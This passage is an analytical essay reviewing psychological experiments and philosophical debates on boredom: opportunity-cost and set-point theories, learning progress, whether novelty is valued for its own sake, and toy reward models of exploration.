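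A more basic objection is to the claim that boredom depends on alternatives. Charney argues in *Can tasks be inherently boring?* that if the only costs of a task are opportunity costs, no task can be boring in itself. Yet psychologists designed vigilance tasks, in which people watch for rare signals, to be tedious. It seems strange to say that such a task would stop being boring if there were nothing else to do.

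A defender can reply that there is nearly always something else to do, because people can think. Ainslie (2013) suggests that boring tasks are unpleasant because they interfere with rewards that people generate for themselves. Daydreaming would be an example. On this view, watching a radar screen is worse than sitting idle because it takes just enough attention to disrupt daydreaming. This reply answers Charney's objection but makes the account harder to test, because an experimenter who removes other distractions, such as a phone, still can't stop people from thinking.

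Danckert and Elpidorou's *In search of boredom* raises another difficulty. People often have to do things with a high opportunity cost, such as filing a tax return. Suppose that finishing the return tonight is worth 10, because of the penalty for filing late, and seeing friends is worth 7. The push to leave is then 7 − 10 = −3, so the person is right to stay but is still bored.

The account seems to need some fact about the current activity itself, beyond its rank among the alternatives. If boredom follows the value of the forgone evening, whether or not leaving would be better, the model can describe someone stuck with a task. But it also wrongly predicts that someone choosing between two superb concerts will be bored at either, because each choice gives up a great deal. Subtracting the worth of the current activity does not help. Two concerts worth 100 and 99 differ by less than the tax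 return and the evening with friends, so the concert-goer would come out as more bored than the person with the tax return. If boredom requires the alternative to be worth more than the current activity, the model predicts that neither person is bored.

Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, tested whether the alternatives affect how boring a task feels. Students chose repeatedly between two of three tasks: adding 1 to each of four digits, adding 3 to each, and doing nothing for ten seconds. They were more likely to choose adding 3 when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was adding 1. The alternative affected their boredom ratings much less. It had no detectable effect on the ratings of 49 students who took part online, but 51 students tested in a laboratory without their phones rated adding 1 as less boring when the alternative was doing nothing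 than when it was adding 3.

An opportunity-cost account predicts a difference in that direction if doing nothing in a laboratory is the worse alternative. But the students may just have rated adding 1 by contrast with the duller task next to it. Embrey and colleagues warn against counting their results as support for the theory. They argue that almost any theory predicts that choices depend on the options available, while Kurzban and colleagues make the bolder prediction that people put less effort into a task when the alternative is better. The students' accuracy stayed the same whatever the alternative was.

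### A set point for engagement

Danckert and Elpidorou propose that boredom depends on how engaged a person is compared with how engaged they want to be. They use "engagement" to mean a willingness to put in effort, together with deliberate attempts to get meaning or information out of something in pursuit of a goal. In their account, each person tracks their level of engagement and compares it with a range that feels right, and boredom is one sign that the level is outside that range.

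Trudel, Risko and colleagues, in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, develop this into an analogy with the regulation of the body. A body that gets too cold shivers until its temperature is back in range, and a bored person looks for something to do until they are engaged again. Neither paper gives an equation, but a minimal version would be

deviation = how far engagement lies below the lower limit or above the upper one

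Suppose someone rates her engagement from 0 to 10 and is comfortable between 4 and 7. A monotonous job that engages her at 3 deviates from that range by 1. Too much complexity can also take her out of the range. If a lecture is impossible to follow, she may strain for a while and then give up, after which it engages her no more than the monotonous job. This model covers both monotony and excessive complexity, as the opportunity-cost model does, but without referring to what else she could be doing.

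The range shifts with experience, which is the biggest difference between boredom and shivering. Trudel and colleagues borrow the term allostasis, which describes how a body changes its targets in anticipation of what it will need. If the woman spends a month on a project that engages her at 8, her comfortable range might rise to between 6 and 9. The monotonous job still engages her at 3, but that is now 3 below her range instead of 1. People can also use past boredom to predict which situations will bore them and prepare, for example by bringing a book.

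Boredom also depends on what a person wants to do. Someone reading a detective novel on a beach wants to relax, so low engagement is within her range for the afternoon. Relaxation takes hardly any effort but is close to the opposite of boredom, so Trudel and colleagues use it to distinguish boredom from lack of effort.

The set-point account is strongest at explaining why some people are bored so often. Their desired range of engagement may be too narrow or too high, or they may misjudge how engaged they are. Because many of them seek strong stimulation, Trudel and colleagues suspect a vicious circle in which people look for more stimulation to escape boredom, find few activities that meet a standard that is already too high, and get bored again. Danckert and Elpidorou add that people prone to boredom often feel a push to do something else but still fail to start anything. An opportunity-cost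 model has trouble explaining this, because in such a model a strong push means that something better is available. In the set-point account, a person may want more engagement than anything around them can provide.

The account's flexibility is also a weakness, because if someone is bored by a task that others enjoy, one can always say that she wanted more engagement. Defenders of predictive processing can likewise always posit an optimistic prediction to explain why people leave a dark room. To avoid this, an experimenter has to measure or set the desired level of engagement beforehand. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest changing how engaging people expect a task to be, and then giving them tasks that vary in how repetitive they are. Neither paper gives a rule for when a deviation from the desired level will produce boredom rather than effort, anxiety or frustration, which are supposed to signal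 deviations too. The model of Agrawal and colleagues is more definite, as it at least assigns boredom and fatigue to different calculations.

### Where the two accounts disagree

The opportunity-cost and set-point accounts can both explain why people are more bored in a room full of things they can't use than in an empty one. In an experiment that Danckert and Elpidorou describe, some people sat alone with their thoughts in an empty room, and others sat in a room with things such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, which they were not allowed to touch. The second group reported more boredom. The usual explanation is that the puzzle raised the opportunity cost of sitting still, but Danckert and Elpidorou point out that it may instead have raised people's expectations of being engaged. It would help to test the two explanations by putting everyone in the same room with the puzzle and telling half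 of them beforehand to expect a dull wait. The puzzle would be equally attractive to both groups, so an opportunity-cost account predicts equal boredom, whereas the set-point account predicts less boredom in the group told to expect a dull wait.

News about an alternative provides another test. Imagine people working at the fixed option while the other one drifts, with half of them getting a free message every few steps that it still pays 0. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, each message brings the value of looking back to zero, so these people should be less bored than those who hear nothing. The set-point account predicts no such difference, provided that the messages are not themselves engaging. (A control group could get equally frequent messages about something irrelevant.)

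The accounts also differ on how the past affects boredom. Suppose two people do the same dull job, with the same alternatives and the same knowledge of them, but one has just had an exciting month and the other a quiet one. In an opportunity-cost model, the past matters only through what it taught them about their options, so they should be equally bored. If the set point follows experience, the person who had the exciting month should be more bored.

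Both accounts could be partly right. A person could do an endless number of other things, and nobody can work out what each is worth. Agrawal and colleagues concede that the value of information is intractable to calculate in most tasks, and that people must approximate it. A standard learned from experience could serve as an approximation, because someone whose surroundings usually offer engaging things to do will come to expect them and will leave a dull task sooner. The approximation would fail when circumstances change suddenly. A sailor who moves from a lively port to a long watch at sea no longer has anything better to do. An agent that calculated opportunity costs correctly would settle into the watch as soon as it knew this, but the sailor's standard would take time to fall, and he would be needlessly bored until it did.

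## What experiments on bored and curious people show

Formulas based on learning predict that people get bored both when they have nothing left to learn from a task and when it is too random to learn. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments on Princeton students, the first of which tests this prediction directly.

In that experiment, 25 students guessed the next number, from 0 to 100, that a machine would generate, and earned more points for closer guesses. Each student played 24 games of 30 guesses and regularly rated their boredom on a slider. In the learnable games, the numbers clustered around a fixed average. In the random games, every number was equally likely. In the disclosed games, the machine showed the number first, so the student only had to copy it. The average ratings come from Geana (2015), in *Information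 Sampling, Learning and Exploration*, the dissertation that first described the work:

| Game | What the player can learn | Points | Average boredom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | The average | Medium | 41 |
| Random | Only that the numbers are random | Low | 63 |
| Disclosed | Nothing | High | 80 |

The students' ratings fit information gain and learning progress better than points or surprise. An agent that cared only about points would have liked the disclosed games best, and one that sought surprise would have liked the random games best. However, the middle position of the random games was not statistically significant. The ratings could also have a more ordinary explanation: copying numbers gives people too little to do, and random games give them too little success.

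The ratings within a game are more informative. Random games started out about as interesting as learnable ones and ended up nearly as boring as disclosed ones. Geana suggests players needed several numbers to realise there was no pattern. This fits information gain well. If a player thinks a game is equally likely to be learnable or random, she gains one bit of information by finding out which it is, even if her guesses never improve.

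Geana and her co-authors measured learning by prediction error, which does not capture that bit. They averaged the change in error from one guess to the next and found that people were less bored in games where the error fell more. The measure accounted for 26% of the variation in boredom according to the paper, and 58% according to the dissertation. Both figures come from averages over groups of games, so the relationship across individual games is probably weaker.

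The measure is also noisy. The changes in error from one guess to the next add up to the difference between the first error and the last, so the errors in between have no effect. Ignoring the direction of each change would not help, because errors vary most from guess to guess in the random games.

Even if error were measured perfectly, it would show little of what a player learns late in a game. Suppose the numbers have a standard deviation of 10, and the player knows this but has no idea of the average. Her expected error is 11.3 points after she has seen one number, 8.4 after ten and 8.1 after 29. The last 19 numbers reduce her expected error by only about a quarter of a point, but they provide 0.77 bits of information about the average, compared with 1.66 bits from the nine before them.

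### Giving up points to leave

In the second experiment, 20 students played the same games but could press a button at any time to start a new game of a randomly chosen kind. A game could last up to 100 guesses, and the session took about 50 minutes however often they switched. They received $12 plus a bonus of up to $7 based on their points. A student would earn the most by switching until a disclosed game came up and then staying in it to the end.

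None of the students did this. They stayed longest in the learnable games and left the disclosed games about as soon as the random ones. A program using the best dispenser lacks this restlessness. The result counts against Peterson and Verstynen's rule, under which a player who is earning the maximum and learning nothing should keep playing. A model that adds information gain to reward can explain the result if it gives enough weight to each bit of information.

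Geana estimates that the students gave up only $1 to $2. She also mentions pilot data in which people offered as much as $40 for a monotonous task still quit much earlier than they should have for the money. The students might also have pressed the button out of curiosity about the next game.

What the students learned about one game's average didn't help them in the next. *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes a game where such knowledge did carry over. Twenty-five people controlled an archer who faced seven waves of up to 35 enemies each and then had one shot at their overlord. Each enemy hit was worth 1 point, and the overlord was worth 30. The enemies in each wave appeared around one position, and these positions clustered around the overlord's.

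The archer had 150 arrows. A player who fought every wave to the end would run out during the fifth and learn nothing from the last two. Under the researchers' model, players should leave early waves quickly, to learn about the overlord, and stay longer in later ones. The players did this, which supports the idea that the value of information explains when people move on. But someone who was merely saving arrows early and using up the rest at the end would have behaved in much the same way. The researchers did not ask the players how bored they were.

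### Alternatives that people cannot take

The third of the original experiments tested whether boredom depends on what else is available. For 20 minutes, 40 students chose between pairs of options with uncertain payoffs. They knew from the start what they would do afterwards, and the researchers reminded them three times. Ten would watch an educational video that other students had rated as very interesting, and ten would count the words in an article about mathematical typography. The rest would play a colour-matching game or do more of the choice task.

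Students who were expecting the video rated the choice task as more boring than students who were expecting to count words. The video would start at the same time whatever the students did, so they were not giving it up by doing the choice task, and the difference in ratings does not directly support an opportunity-cost account. In the model with Gain and Need, an agent that understood that the start time was fixed would be no more bored than one waiting to count words. Geana and colleagues suggest that people estimate the value of their alternatives for their surroundings as a whole, and then apply the estimate even where it is irrelevant. On the set-point account, looking forward to the video raised the level of engagement that students wanted. The students may also have just rated the task by comparison with the video.

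Students who were more bored also chose the less familiar option more often, but the relationship was significant only in games with six free choices (p = 0.02), not in games with one (p = 0.17). Exploring is useful only when there are later choices to make, so this pattern fits the idea that boredom promotes useful exploration. However, the more bored students also chose more randomly, which could mean they were paying less attention.

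The statistics for these experiments contain some errors. The second experiment's statistics imply 24 participants instead of 20, and the third experiment compares two different groups with a test meant for repeated measurements of the same people. The direction of the results is therefore more trustworthy than the exact p-values.

In a larger and more careful test, Struk, Scholer and colleagues (2020), in *Rich environments, dull experiences*, compared an empty room with a room containing a forbidden Lego puzzle, a laptop and other distractions. They registered their hypothesis in advance and tested 228 students for 15 minutes each. A camera hidden in a coffee mug recorded whether the students followed the rules. Among the 182 who did, average boredom on a scale from 1 to 9 was 4.47 in the room full of things to do and 3.62 in the empty one. The difference is fairly modest, at 0.39 standard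 deviations (p = 0.006), and including the rule-breakers hardly changes it.

An opportunity-cost account predicts this result, but it also predicts that students in the fuller room would have a stronger wish to do something. They rated this wish only slightly higher, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). Struk and colleagues suggest that the effect on wanting may be too small for their sample to detect, or that boredom can increase without a stronger wish to do something. If the second explanation is right, a formula for the push to leave does not fully describe what people report as boredom.

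Embrey and colleagues offered the choice between adding digits and doing nothing both online and in a laboratory. The odds of choosing the harder task were 2.55 times as high in the laboratory, where students had no phones and nothing else to do. People who choose to do nothing at home can look out of the window or talk to a friend, so an opportunity-cost account predicts that they will choose the harder task less often there. But students may also work harder when they have come to a laboratory for a study, and the researchers did not assign them to the two settings at random.

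### Evidence for a set point

Direct tests of the set-point account are scarcer. Trudel and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, people did a task similar to air traffic control at different levels of difficulty, and the easiest and hardest versions were the most boring. In the other, people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer that made them either win or lose every round, and those who felt they had very little control or a great deal were the most bored.

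Trudel and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments measure engagement only indirectly. An account based on learning progress predicts the same pattern, because people stop improving at tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter would have to change how much engagement people want while keeping what they can learn constant.

In *Cognitive homeostasis*, a thesis on the same theory, Trudel found that inducing boredom produced a stronger stress response, as measured by the vagus nerve's influence on the heart. How accurately people counted their heartbeats was unrelated to how prone they were to boredom, although the theory suggests that people who are often bored might be bad at reading signals from their own bodies. The stress response is consistent with a set point, but also with any other account in which boredom is unpleasant.

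### Variety with nothing to learn

In the random number games, variation did not keep people interested for long. But when Seiler and colleagues had people choose between buttons that showed pictures, most preferred the button with more varied pictures, although neither had a pattern to learn. Both findings make sense if people like learnable tasks best, then unpredictable ones, then monotonous ones. The average ratings in the number games followed the same order.

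Another experiment, with 148 people, measured how much variety matters. Each person worked through 13 pairs of buttons, making 100 choices for each pair. Each button drew on a collection of 1 to 64 pictures. People preferred eight pictures to a single picture more strongly than they preferred 64 to eight, although the ratio is eight to one in both cases.

The entropy of the pictures a person has actually seen explains this better than the entropy of the whole collections, which does not explain it because it differs by 3 bits in both cases. Someone who has pressed each button 50 times has typically seen only about 35 of the 64 pictures, most of them just once or twice. The entropy of the pictures seen then differs by about 2.1 bits between the collections of 64 and eight, and by about 2.9 bits between those of eight and one. This difference predicted people's choices similarly well whether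 the collections were large or small. A model that combined it with each person's habit of favouring one of the two buttons predicted up to 77% of choices.

These results support entropy as a description of what people choose, but they are harder to explain by information gain. People need about 22 presses on average to see all eight pictures in the smaller collection, and after that they have almost nothing left to learn from it. Satiation could explain the preference at least as well, because switching between eight pictures gives the appeal of each one time to recover. Testing people again after a break could distinguish between the two explanations.

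### Following progress

Fitting a model to free choices is a more direct way to test whether people follow their own learning progress. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, analysed data from 382 people who played an online game in which they guessed which of two foods each monster liked. In three of the four families of monsters, the monster's appearance determined its preference, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, preferences were random. After 15 practice guesses on each family, players made 250 more and could choose the family each time. They received $1 however well they did.

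The researchers told about half of the players to learn as much as they could for a test. These players spent 37% of their time on the family that nobody could learn, compared with 23% for the others. The instruction thus led many of them into a version of the noise trap.

Ten and colleagues then modelled how attractive each family was to a player:

attraction = a × recent accuracy + b × recent progress

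Recent accuracy is the share of correct answers in the last 15 guesses about that family, and recent progress is the difference in accuracy between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. The weights a and b can differ between players, and either can be negative. If a is negative, the player prefers families she often gets wrong.

This model did better than models with only accuracy or only progress for 71% of the players with a test ahead and 74% of the others, even after a penalty for its extra weight. Progress therefore helps to predict what people choose, but it does not attract everyone. The average normalised weight on progress was 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both, so many players must have tended to move away from families on which they were improving.

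Of the players whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose families they often got wrong. The first group also spent less time on the random family. Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress would predict both results, though the players had to estimate their progress from very little data. When someone guesses at random, the difference between her accuracy over eight guesses and her accuracy over the previous seven has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, so even the random family would often have seemed to offer progress.

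In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People were more likely to stay while they were making more progress. When they moved, they favoured environments that looked new and those where they expected to make progress. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) report that 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game about finding hidden characters also preferred activities that were newer and offered more progress. Both studies support progress as a reason to stay, but a formula that contains only progress leaves out the attraction of novelty.

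Researchers also disagree about how to define progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the formula should use the size of a change in performance, whatever its direction. If a player suddenly starts to get a familiar family wrong, the family's rule may have changed, giving her something new to learn. Ten and colleagues' formula counts the drop in performance as negative progress. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments to distinguish between the definitions.

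Learning progress is a rate, so an answer that takes twice as long to find offers half as much progress per minute. If interest is proportional to learning progress, that answer should be half as interesting. But *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that the effort people expect to make has no effect on their curiosity. Curiosity may depend on how much people expect to learn in total, with time and effort mattering only when they decide whether to look for the answer.

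### Boredom over time

Boredom ratings usually rise during an experiment, and almost every formula can explain why. As people continue, they have less left to learn and become more satiated, and their alternatives may become more valuable. In the number games, boredom rose at a similar rate in all three kinds of game, which suggests that much of the increase was unrelated to what people could learn from each game. Boredom also rose in Seiler and colleagues' study, whichever buttons people chose.

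In Embrey and colleagues' experiment, the odds of choosing the harder task fell by about 1% with each choice, or by about 45% over the session. Fatigue seems a better explanation than boredom, because if growing boredom had been the main influence, students should have become keener to avoid the dullest option.

*Not so average* tracked people's boredom during a physical task that demanded more and more effort, and found that some people became less bored as it went on. A downward trend in boredom predicted that a person would persist for longer, but the overall level of boredom did not. This is a problem for the simple claim that opportunity costs rise with time on a task, unless one can predict for whom they will fall. A single rating at the end of an experiment also can't show a trend, so it can miss what matters most for the decision to leave.

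If boredom is useful because it makes people move on, moving on should relieve it. *Fast forward to boredom* tested this in seven experiments with a total of 1,223 people. Bored people switched between videos or skipped ahead, and people expected this to help, but switching made them more bored and less satisfied, even when they could choose any video on YouTube. The results were less clear for online articles and for non-students.

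An agent that compared its options correctly would not keep making this mistake. People may make it because a video takes a few minutes to become interesting, so someone who switches after judging the first few seconds keeps restarting that wait. Switching may also remind people how many other videos they could be watching, which would raise the opportunity cost of each one.

### What boredom ratings measure

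Most of this evidence relies on people saying how bored they are, and how they are asked can affect their answers. In the number games, students rated their boredom by moving a slider from its previous position. Late in the learnable games, they had little left to learn but still reported less boredom than in the disclosed games. Geana thinks they may have been reluctant to move the slider far enough. Frequent questions about boredom may also make people notice it more.

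Choices avoid this problem but do not measure quite the same thing as reported boredom. Among 53 of Seiler and colleagues' participants, those who avoided the monotonous button more tended to report more boredom, but the correlation was 0.32, so the two measures share only about 10% of their variation.

Physiology has not yet provided a better measure. Trudel and colleagues note that studies of heart rate and skin conductance are split almost evenly between finding high and low arousal, although people usually describe boredom as a low-arousal state. Someone nodding off in a lecture and someone desperate to leave it may both say they are very bored, but a formula that predicts when people walk out would have to distinguish between them.

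## Whether boredom is a means or an end

In the number-guessing experiments, students left the games that gave the most points, although staying would have earned them more money. Perhaps they wanted the money but were misled by a restlessness that usually leads people to something better. Boredom would then have instrumental value, meaning it is worth having for what it brings about. Or perhaps they wanted variety and were willing to earn less to get it. Variety would then have final value, and someone who gave it up for a higher score would lose something the score doesn't measure.

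### An optimiser that settles down

In a 2009 essay in praise of boredom, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people value novelty for its own sake. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An ideal optimiser explores only while it expects the results to be worth the resources it uses. After that it repeats its best method for ever.
2. People want new experiences to keep coming. They would think it a loss to repeat the best one for ever, even if no search could turn up a better one.
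3. The human desire for novelty is therefore not just a good way of exploring. Evolution produced it because exploring helped people's ancestors, but people now want novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex when they are using contraception.

Yudkowsky's example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it puts a lot of effort into finding better ways to harvest matter from stars and turn it into paperclips. As the improvements get smaller, it shifts effort from research to production, always using the best method it has found. It may hardly need to experiment, because it can rule out most methods by reasoning. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who share many human pleasures but lack boredom. They might all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game over and over, while machines without feelings look for a better game.

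The value of information supports the first premise. An agent that has tried the option worth 0.9 or 0.1 has nothing more to find out and takes the better option in every later round. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a later essay, makes the same point about curiosity. An agent doesn't have to enjoy discovery to investigate, because it can estimate how useful the information would be.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted the second premise. He replied that plenty of people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car or a new partner, it is often for the status. Yudkowsky answered that even these people don't eat the same meal every day or see the same film each time they go to the cinema. This is a fair reply to the claim that they want no variety, but it doesn't show that they want variety for its own sake, since a varied diet is healthier and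 satiation makes the same meal less enjoyable.

A difference between human boredom and ideal exploration would also not show that people want novelty for its own sake. The difference might arise because people are bad at calculating the value of information and rely on a rule of thumb. Behavior produced by a misfiring rule of thumb need not reflect a goal, just as someone who mistakes a garden hose for a snake and jumps back has no desire to avoid hoses. To show that novelty is an end, one has to show that people would still want it after they understood that it would bring them nothing else.

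### Boredom as a by-product of any search

Tim Tyler, a persistent online critic of Yudkowsky, replied that boredom is a universal instrumental value. Almost any agent with a difficult goal has to search through many possibilities, and it will search badly if it keeps returning to the same few. Doing science or building spaceships requires trying new things, so an agent pursuing such a goal will avoid getting stuck even if nobody programs it to value novelty. On Tyler's view, the paperclip machine stops exploring only because Yudkowsky chose an example where the search is over.

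Tyler also thinks human boredom looks like an approximation to efficient search. Boredom depends on the task, and people seldom tire for long of essentials such as food and sex. A gold-mining machine would show the same pattern, since it would never get bored of digging profitable holes but would soon give up on research that led nowhere. Yudkowsky was unpersuaded and said that the mathematics of exploration and exploitation produces nothing like human boredom.

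Each relies on an assumption about the world. Yudkowsky's optimiser can stop exploring only if it has nothing left to learn and the world does not change. In an unchanging world, an ideal reasoner whose prior has finite entropy eventually runs out of things to learn, but one with limited computing power may keep finding better methods for a very long time. If the alternatives change, like the drifting option, even an ideal agent has to keep checking them. So "for ever" is too strong a claim about every optimiser.

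Tyler's reply shows that an agent may always have a reason to explore, but exploration can take up very little of its time. UCB1, for example, never stops choosing a poor option but chooses it more and more rarely.

The same thing can happen when there is always something new to try. Suppose Yudkowsky's aliens test one new game every day, for ever, and everyone plays the best game found so far. If the quality of each game is an independent draw from the same distribution, the game tested on day n has a probability of 1/n of being the best yet. The expected number of different games that people play in the first million days is then

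1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 14.4

Over nearly three thousand years, the aliens test a million games and play about 14. They also change favourites less often as time passes. After any number of days, the current favourite has an even chance of lasting at least that many days more.

If game designers learn from earlier games, improvements will come more often, and if every game is better than the last, people will play a new one each day. An optimising civilisation could therefore provide a lot of variety while its methods were improving quickly. But the variety would come from the improvements, so it would decline as they slowed. Tyler's argument gives people no reason to switch between two games they know to be equally good, or to leave the best game for a different but slightly worse one.

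### A term in the brain's reward function

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns and what this implies for AI safety, objected when another writer called boredom instrumental to other values. He pointed out that whether boredom is instrumental depends on the timescale. Over evolutionary time, selection favors reproductive success, and friendship and avoiding pain are instrumental to that too. Within one person's lifetime, he thinks boredom is a negative term in the brain's reward function, so people find it unpleasant without first working out that leaving would help them.

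Byrnes compares this to a fear of heights. Avoiding cliffs helps people stay alive and achieve other things, but that is not why they back away from an edge. He argues that people are born with the fear and would have it even if they grew up somewhere it was useless.

The other writer replied that boredom also helps people within their own lifetimes by leading them to useful things to do, and that an AI that never got bored would be bad at open-ended work. Byrnes disagreed. If he wanted to make a humanlike AI as capable as possible, he would give it strong boredom during its "childhood" and let the drive fade to zero. By then the AI would have learned more flexible strategies for deciding when to move on, which would work better than boredom. In this design, boredom is a means for the designer, even though the young agent experiences it as bad in itself.

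If Byrnes is right about the brain, boredom is a term in its reward function and doesn't usually come from calculating that exploring would be useful. But people don't necessarily value such a term on reflection. Pain is probably one too, and most patients accept an anaesthetic before surgery. A person with a fear of heights may gladly have it treated. Facts about the brain's reward function don't determine whether boredom is more like a fear to get rid of or a standard to keep.

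### A hundred films and a hundred lives

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on decision theory, compared boredom with what psychologists call scope insensitivity. Most people would pay much less than 100 times the price of one ticket to see the same film 100 times. They would also pay much less to save 100 strangers than 100 times what they would pay to save one, which is scope insensitivity. Dai noted in 2009 that Yudkowsky treats scope insensitivity as an error but boredom as something precious that evolution has given people.

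Dai distinguishes between feelings that fail to add up and choices that fail to add up. The hundredth viewing of a film gives less pleasure than the first, and saving two lives does not feel twice as good as saving one. A person's choices need not follow the same pattern as her feelings. She can accept that her sympathy will not grow a hundredfold and still decide to give a hundred times as much. Yudkowsky urges people to do this with lives, using the slogan "shut up and multiply". Nobody gives the same advice about films, because it would be absurd to sit through the hundredth viewing as though one were not bored.

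Dai's explanation is that people value watching a film only for the good feelings it gives them, whereas at least some people value a stranger's life apart from how saving it makes them feel. He warns against inferring that strangers' lives have this further value from the fact that saving them feels good, because the same reasoning would apply to good films, which also feel good to watch.

One reader objected that the comparison is uneven, since the 100 strangers are different people and the 100 viewings are of one film. The closest match would be saving the same accident-prone person 100 times. Another explained the difference with a single utility function. If utility is the square root of the number of viewings, then 100 viewings are worth only 10 times as much as one. But lives saved add to a world population of about eight billion, and over such a short stretch the square root is almost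 a straight line:

√(8,000,000,100) − √(8,000,000,000) ≈ 100 × [√(8,000,000,001) − √(8,000,000,000)]

The two sides differ by only a few parts in a billion, so the same curve produces boredom with films while keeping the value of saving lives almost exactly proportional to the number saved. This works only if what matters is the total number of people alive. If someone cares instead about how many people she has personally saved, her count starts from zero, and the hundredth rescue would matter as little as the hundredth viewing.

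Under Dai's distinction, if a film is valuable only for the pleasure it gives, a viewer whose pleasure never declined would have no reason to stop rewatching it. To hold that novelty has final value, Yudkowsky has to claim that the viewer should still choose something new even when her feelings no longer favour it.

Dai guessed that, after careful thought, people would give up some of their boredoms and keep others. A music lover may regret that a favourite piece no longer moves him, and a wife may wish she were still as much in love as she once was. Either might remove that particular boredom if they could. But someone who removed a few boredoms and left the rest might end up repeating the one thing they still enjoyed.

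### Editing boredom away

*Utopic Nightmares*, an essay on imaginary perfect societies, proposes that people could eventually edit boredom out of their minds or choose when to feel it. It grants that boredom has been useful, for example in driving science, and does not suggest removing it now. The proposal is for a future in which people control their surroundings almost completely and further progress brings too little to make up for a life of less than perfect pleasure. If people then missed the excitement of unpredictability, they could edit that feeling as well.

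A reader of the essay doubted that such a point would come. No finite list of axioms settles every question in mathematics, so there will always be problems that require new ideas. His example was the busy beaver numbers, which give the longest running time of any program of each size that eventually stops. No single method computes them all, and finding more of them will take new mathematics. He thought music, dance and poetry were probably just as inexhaustible.

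This undermines the idea that boredom will become useless because people have discovered everything, but an endless supply of problems may contain only a limited number of useful ones. The paperclip machine would have no reason to compute most busy beaver numbers. The reader's stronger point was about values. He said that for him, living in a steady state, or in a finite set of repeating ones, would be morally equivalent to death. The essayist asked whether, if the discoveries did run out, he would accept a way to feel exactly the same thrill without them, and the reader said he would rather die.

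That is a clear statement of a final value, although the value may not be placed on novelty. The thrill in the author's question is a feeling of discovery when there is nothing to discover, and the reader compared it to a drug that keeps people happy but cuts them off from reality. He might be objecting more to the feeling being false than to its being repeated.

### An agent that feels a constant

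*Against Against Boredom* replied to the proposal with what its author calls a toy moral theory. At each time the agent estimates how many future states it could still reach, a number close in spirit to empowerment. Write Nₜ for this number. A dead agent can reach nothing, so its number is 0. What is good for the agent is a high Nₜ at some future time, but what it feels is the change from one step to the next, which it uses to learn what to do:

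feeling = Nₜ − Nₜ₋₁

An agent that gains options feels pleasure, and one that loses them feels pain. If it reaches a point that it can't easily improve on, the number stops changing and it feels nothing. The essay observes that evolution could have added a constant:

feeling = Nₜ − Nₜ₋₁ + c

The agent would enjoy being stuck if c were positive and suffer if c were negative. The essay suggests that people suffer in this way because suffering stops them from settling for too little. Editing boredom away amounts to raising c, which the author considers wrong because it would improve the agent's feelings but not its real situation.

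A constant has less influence than this suggests. Suppose an ideal agent wants the highest discounted total of its rewards Rₜ, and a designer adds c to every one. If the agent lives for ever, the new total is

E[Σ γᵗ(Rₜ + c)] = E[Σ γᵗRₜ] + c/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the value of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). With c = −1 and γ = 0.99, every policy loses 100 points. Two policies worth 5,000 and 4,000 become worth 4,900 and 3,900, so the agent's choice doesn't change. Nor does it change if the agent has a fixed lifespan. The constant applies whether the agent explores or stays put, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

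This changes if the agent can affect how long it lives. When it lives for T steps, the constant contributes

c × E[(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)]

A positive c then makes a longer life more attractive, and a negative c a shorter one. Suppose the toy agent can reach 100 states, has 50 steps left, can't improve its position and does not discount. If it stays alive, its feelings add up to 50c. If it dies on the next step, it loses 100, receives c once and feels nothing afterwards, for a total of −100 + c. An agent that maximizes its total feelings would stay alive if c = −1, since −50 is better than −101, but would choose to die if c = −3, since −103 is better than −150. A large negative constant thus gives an ideal agent a reason to end its life but no reason to explore.

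For imperfect learners, the constant can have the effect hoped for in the essay. Suppose a simple learner expects 0 from any action it has not tried and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. It knows that one lever gives 0.2 but has never pulled another that would give 0.6.

| Constant | Familiar lever | Expected from the untried lever | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
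| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | Stays with the familiar lever |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | Tries the other, gets 0.1 and keeps it |
| +0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | Stays with the familiar lever |

The negative constant helps because it lowers the reward from the familiar lever but not the reward the learner expects from the untried one, so the untried lever looks better by comparison. Once the learner has tried every lever, the constant has no further effect, and the learner settles on the best one.

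The essay likens a negative c to simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes moves to a worse position to escape one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The standard version accepts a loss with probability e^(−loss/temperature). It accepts a fall from 100 to 80 about 14% of the time at a temperature of 10, and about 2% of the time at a temperature of 5. Adding a constant to every value leaves the loss at 20 and the probability of accepting it unchanged, so temperature is a better counterpart to restlessness. This restlessness is temporary, because the method gradually lowers the temperature until it stops accepting losses.

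Ordinary boredom is not constant either, since it goes away when a person finds something better to do. A penalty that applied only when Nₜ stayed the same would be closer to ordinary boredom, and it would change even an ideal agent's choices. With a penalty of 1 per step, the stuck agent would lose 50 over 50 steps. But it could avoid nearly all of this loss by moving back and forth between a position with 100 reachable states and one with 99, so the penalty works only with a good criterion for what counts as repetition.

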